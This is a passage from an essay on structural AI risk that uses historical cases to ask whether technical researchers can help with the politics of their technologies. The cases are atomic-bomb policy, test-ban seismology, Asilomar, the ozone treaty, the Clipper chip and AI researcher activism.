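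The race between developers fits the conditions less well. Courts can do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and voters could demand a limit beforehand, but only on developers in their own country.

Elections and independent courts are the best existing defense against power centralization, and they may be enough while they remain strong. But part of the risk is that someone will use AI to weaken them. Gradual disempowerment would similarly reduce the wages, bargaining power and political influence that people now use to correct markets and governments. For both risks, the objection that existing safeguards are enough is much more convincing in the early stages than in the late ones.

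Some of the best-known successes also depended on named owners. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with aviation and medicines, where the public is most exposed to failures but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect the public. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft before anyone sues its maker. Even the bread supply relies on inspectors who check food and courts that enforce contracts. Saeri and colleagues say comparable arrangements for AI are still new or don't exist.

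## Historical cases of scientists working on the politics of their technologies

Scientists have worked on the politics of earlier technologies, and we know how those efforts ended, whereas it is too early to know whether anyone will manage the structural risks of AI. We compare the cases by what technical skill contributed, who handled the politics, what the participants left out, and what happened next. If technical researchers are right to neglect structural AI risk, technical skill should have contributed little in these cases, or scientists should have done best when they left the politics to others.

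### Two reports in June 1945

By June 1945, American physicists had almost finished building an atomic bomb. They had started because they feared that Germany would build one first, and Germany had now surrendered. In *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the government about what to do next (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but they thought they had a duty to advise because almost nobody outside the project knew of the danger.

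Franck and his colleagues considered three ways the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. They thought secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else wouldn't prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a weaker country to strike first. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after their report.

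They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not an agreement to control the bomb was achievable. If an agreement was achievable, using the bomb without warning would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was achievable, the country should hide the bomb for as long as possible to extend its lead. But the argument also relied on the military judgment that the first bombs might not break Japan's will to fight, and physicists had no special knowledge of that. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb fell, though historians still dispute how much the bombs had to do with it.

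Five days after the Franck Report, four of the project's leading physicists gave the opposite advice. They were the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they wanted the government to tell Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union about the bomb beforehand. They ended by denying that they had any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

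The disclaimer in that last sentence is an early version of the division-of-labor defense, but the panel had just answered a political question, and its advice was no less political than Franck's. Even the panel's most technical finding, that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, depended on how Japan's leaders would react.

Neither report seems to have changed the decision. The Interim Committee had concluded on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee was chaired by Secretary of War Henry Stimson and consisted almost entirely of civilians. It had a scientific panel partly to appease the growing discontent among the project's scientists, according to the museum. The case is poor evidence about the quality of scientists'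 political judgment because the officials had already made up their minds, but it does show that physicists could forecast an arms race fairly well.

### A plan to control the atom

Franck and his colleagues also suggested two ways an agreement might work. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, although this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could let countries produce as much as they liked and keep track of every pound. Tracking would become harder once countries could use fissile material repeatedly to make more of it from thorium. They called these preliminary ideas for "statesmen and international lawyers" to study, and insisted that no agreement would be safe without real inspections.

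The American government had a detailed plan for international control within a year. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) describes an international agency that would take over only the activities dangerous to international security and leave other research free. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Compton, three of the four physicists who had denied any special competence in political problems, soon helped work out the details of a control system, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

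The effort failed. From 1946 to 1957 the United States insisted on working controls before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union insisted on banning the bomb first. Franck and his colleagues had believed that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. But knowing how to track uranium didn't help either government decide which should take the first risk.

This is the strongest historical case for the defense of neglect. The scientists failed even though they were among the best in the world, had their government's support, and were dealing with a dangerous material that inspectors could weigh. Part of their work proved useful later, since the International Atomic Energy Agency now checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material much as Franck's committee proposed. But it does so mainly in countries that have promised not to build bombs, while the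 original plan was meant to stop the great powers.

### Seismology and the test ban

After ten years of deadlock, the American and Soviet governments looked for a more limited agreement, and in 1957 they began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out first how to detect violations. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem, but he agreed to technical talks in May 1958. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

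The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. Delegates came from eight countries, though Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. But an explosion deep underground releases no radioactive debris, so detectors must pick out its seismic waves from those of thousands of earthquakes. The experts had data from only one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

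The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's proposal but didn't settle whether a country could veto an inspection of a suspicious event on its territory.

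The delegates could use physics to calculate how many posts a given level of detection required, but not to decide whether a five-kiloton detection threshold was good enough. Richards and Zavales criticize an earlier American panel, chaired by Hans Bethe, for mixing technical and political judgments. Its members judged that a test ban would bring the United States large political advantages at little risk, though none of them was a diplomat or political scientist. The panel also failed to consider how a country might deliberately hide a test, an omission that opponents of the ban could easily attack.

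New American tests in October 1958 suggested that detection would be harder than the experts had thought. When they met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over the same data. If Y is the size of an explosion in kilotons and M is its seismic magnitude, the two sides' formulas were

United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton, where log Y is zero, they differ by more than half a magnitude. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000, and each side's estimate suited its government. Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the seismograph the Americans had used, and no American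 criticized it.

Bethe was a partial exception. He represented his government in the negotiations and strongly supported arms control, but he defended a theory that hurt the policy he wanted. According to the theory, a country could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 if it exploded the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would make a ban much harder to verify.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Richards and Zavales think doubts about seismology did a lot to prevent a complete ban, which the leaders of all three negotiating countries apparently favored. On this account, the missing technology limited what governments could agree on. Another possible reason is that the public mainly feared fallout, which had killed a Japanese fisherman in 1954, and underground testing greatly reduced fallout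 while letting weapons designers continue their work.

Meanwhile, both superpowers had begun spending heavily on seismology. In 1958 only a few dozen institutions practiced it, and they mostly kept their records on paper. The American program, Project Vela Uniform, followed the advice of a panel of leading seismologists and developed the technical basis for all later American test ban negotiations, according to *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*. It also paid for standard seismographs around the world, 52 of which were in place by 1962. *Seismograph diplomacy* reports that the Americans presented the network to its host countries as basic science and didn't disclose its full surveillance purpose.

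By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. This supports the theory that tractability is endogenous. Someone who judged the problem in 1958 would have seen one usable test, poor instruments and a tiny field. Ten years of funding, equipment and training, prompted by a political need, turned seismology into a modern quantitative science.

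The politics moved much more slowly. The nuclear powers conducted over 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the negotiations of the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit such tests to 150 kilotons, but governments didn't sign a complete ban until 1996. Republican opposition then blocked American ratification, according to a review of a book by the seismologist Lynn Sykes. Richards was still lecturing at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026) about policymakers who reject firm technical conclusions on test monitoring. Better seismology removed one good argument against the ban, but many opponents had other reasons. Proposals for verifying limits on AI training could meet the same obstacle.

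### What Asilomar left out

In the 1970s, biologists had to control their own research. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the result into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, thought this was dangerous, and Berg postponed the experiment. A year later, a new method made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. A committee that Berg chaired then asked laboratories around the world to pause some kinds of experiments until they could be discussed at a conference.

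*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) found that every laboratory complied with the pause. This was a notable success in coordination, because each laboratory risked losing discoveries to any competitor that ignored it.

Most participants in the February 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California, were scientists. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended matching safety precautions to the estimated risk of an experiment. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The highest level required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues considered a few experiments, such as those with genes for toxins, too dangerous to do for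 the time being.

Berg and colleagues also said which skills they lacked. Molecular biologists didn't usually study how bacteria survive in the wild, so the statement called for joint research with people who did. Early AI safety agendas were rarely this specific about what other fields should contribute.

Lawyers and funders mattered too. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak, explained on the last night how courts might treat scientists whose experiments hurt someone. Grace reports that this frightened the participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants, and since it funded most of the field, nearly all researchers had to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily.

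The organizers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the conference. Berg and David Baltimore, another organizer, told Grace that it succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They thought the format was unsuitable for disputes over values, such as the one over stem cells. This supports the defense of neglect, since the scientists did well on the part of the problem that suited their training.

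Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* attributes the exclusion of weapons from the 1975 Asilomar conference to the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments had signed in 1972 and which seemed to have largely resolved the matter. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, gives a more critical explanation. She calls Asilomar "inherently political" and argues that it supported an earlier decision to rely on voluntary safety controls, so the organizers had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

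Both could be true. The participants wanted to avoid outside regulation, and most of them had experiments waiting. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. One of the conference's working groups recommended an international treaty against military uses, but the published summary doesn't mention weapons.

Leaving the problem of biological weapons to others went badly in this case. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which was supposed to have resolved the issue. Nobody can show that a discussion at Asilomar would have prevented this, and Baltimore thinks natural organisms still make more effective weapons than engineered ones. But the treaty covered the problem only formally, because it had no inspections to check compliance. At an anniversary meeting in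 2025, participants drafted a new condemnation of biological weapons.

It is also hard to say how much harm Asilomar prevented. The dangers that prompted it turned out to be almost nonexistent. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers thought, so one of the main safeguards would have worked less well than expected. Grace concludes that the conference improved everyday laboratory safety and helped biologists avoid regulation, which was good for them but not necessarily for everyone else.

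### Ozone and the search for substitutes

The ozone treaty dealt with a harm that was real. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and the cleaning of electronics. These chemicals are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

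Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet light. Each company caused only a small part of the damage, and a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to its competitors, so the problem was structural.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs before the end of the century. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Lawyers and negotiators, rather than chemists, devised this remedy for what was, in the strict sense, a structural problem.

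Scientists and engineers still took part in almost every step. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits regularly with the help of expert panels. Some panelists were engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they knew how quickly each use could end. They found, for example, that electronics makers could clean circuit boards with other solvents or sometimes skip the cleaning altogether. As substitutes became available, governments agreed in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and they later brought the date forward.

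Critch and Krueger's optimist cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of people coordinating by non-technical means. The treaty itself was non-technical, but its limits would probably have been weaker if nobody had known how to replace CFCs. This case fits well with Critch's own argument that governments demand what looks achievable.

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to limit them under the Montreal Protocol until 2016.

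### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government announced a chip that would strongly encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the design of the Clipper chip. Before each conversation, the chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the key for that conversation. The receiving chip would work only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in that many would pass. Blaze calculated that a user could find a fake block that worked in about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the government's strong encryption without the police being able to recover the key from the block.

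A 42-minute delay is impractical for a phone call, but less so for e-mail or stored files. The finding mattered mainly because it discredited the sponsors' claims about what the system would do. A lawyer could have objected to Clipper on privacy grounds, but couldn't have found this flaw.

The government gave up on Clipper within a few years, and Blaze's work was only one of the causes. Civil liberties groups campaigned against the chip, few people bought it, and American companies feared losing foreign customers to competitors whose products had no back door. In 1997 Blaze and ten other specialists warned that any large system for giving governments access to keys would be expensive and create new security risks. The government relaxed most of its controls on exporting encryption in 2000. The technical critics of Clipper had powerful commercial allies, which critics of an AI race may not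 have.

Winning that argument didn't stop mass surveillance. A 1994 law required American telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. Encryption also does little to hide who communicates with whom, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of those contacts on an enormous scale.

Snowden's revelations led the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway to criticize his own field in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He argued that cryptography is inherently political because it determines who can do what with information and so shifts power between people. He thought academic cryptographers had produced impressive mathematics but done little about mass surveillance, and had come to choose problems that interested one another.

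One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people use an e-mail address as a public key, so a sender doesn't have to look up a separate one. But a central authority has to issue everyone's secret key and could therefore read everyone's messages. Researchers can treat this authority as a technical assumption, though it concentrates power much as the Clipper chip would have.

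If Rogaway is right, dividing the work into technical and political halves can fail even when capable people do both. A political scientist who reads only the finished policy won't see a choice that a cryptographer made in a definition years earlier. Technical people have a reason to examine the political effects of their designs, because others may not notice those effects until the system is in use. This doesn't make every cryptographer responsible for surveillance policy, and many results in the field favor no one in particular.

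### AI researchers as a political force

Technical people can also influence politics by refusing certain work. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers from 2013 to 2019. Three thousand Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense, and Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. That year, 50 researchers also refused to work with a South Korean university because they believed it was helping an arms company with autonomous weapons. The university soon said it wouldn't work on such weapons.

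Belfield gives two explanations for these successes. Officials listen to experts who broadly agree with one another, particularly when an issue is new and technical. Employers listen because they can't easily replace their researchers. Some AI specialists with little experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign of how scarce they were.

The argument from comparative advantage considers only the work people do, but technical people also have influence on structural risk because they hold jobs that are hard to fill. A machine learning researcher may know much less about arms control than a political scientist does, yet the researcher's resignation will affect an AI company far more. This kind of influence requires no special knowledge of politics.

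These campaigns also show the limits of changing one company at a time. Other contractors continued Project Maven without Google. Two Google employees complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons, but the company dropped that promise in 2025. International action has also been slow. Governments agreed in 2013 to consider autonomous weapons at the United Nations, partly because of the AI researchers' efforts, but more than a decade of talks produced no binding treaty.

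Belfield was unsure whether the researchers' influence would last. Universities were training many more of them, which could make each one easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. A larger community might also agree on less.

### Famous successes and forgotten attempts

These cases aren't a fair sample, because successful attempts are more likely to be remembered. The historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), and people rarely write books about a conference that changed nothing. Suppose scientists make 100 attempts to influence the politics of their technologies, and ten succeed. If historians remember nine of the successes but only five of the failures, the success rate among known attempts will be nine out of 14, or 64%, when the true rate is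 10%.

Selection of this kind makes the cases useless for estimating how often technical people succeed, which a researcher deciding on a career also needs to know. It matters less for whether they can contribute at all, because one success is enough to show that they can. The ozone and seismology cases are good evidence of this, and they contradict the strongest form of the claim that technical skill doesn't help with structural problems.

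Leo Szilard's career shows that even a gifted scientist may have little influence on the politics of a technology. Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, realized by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, 11 years before the first bomb. Grace also studied his efforts, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes the results. Szilard secretly patented the idea that year, either to keep it hidden or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. The government set up a committee, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American program.

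Szilard had more success persuading physicists not to publish sensitive results. However, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and the effort largely collapsed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Grace concludes that the publication led several powers to start weapons programs. Szilard's efforts probably still slowed the German program somewhat, but that program ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

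Szilard's campaign and the pause before Asilomar were both attempts at voluntary restraint, and both depended on every important laboratory agreeing to give something up. The biologists asked for a short pause in peacetime and had the support of leading journals and the US National Academy of Sciences, whereas Szilard was asking scientists in rival countries to keep quiet indefinitely as a war approached. These conditions probably explain the difference in outcome better than the scientists' political skill does.

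Conditions also differed in ways that make the successes hard to transfer to AI.

| Case | Whose cooperation mattered most | How clear the harm was | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban of 1963 | Three governments | Fallout had already made people ill | Instruments could detect most banned tests from a distance |
| Asilomar | Laboratories that mostly shared one funder | Speculative, but tied to specific experiments | The funder could withhold grants |
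| Ozone treaty | A fairly small number of chemical producers and their governments | Scientists had measured the loss of ozone | Governments could track production and trade |
| Clipper chip | One government | Blaze could demonstrate the flaw | Other specialists could repeat the test |

A race between AI companies in several countries lacks most of these advantages, since no single funder supports all the developers and the worst harms haven't happened yet. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that biologists found it easier to agree at Asilomar because their field was small, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such a voluntary agreement harder today.

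A recent example supports Rees's point. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can design genetic sequences, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its release, according to Rice University, a user had put the viral data back in and made the altered model available online.
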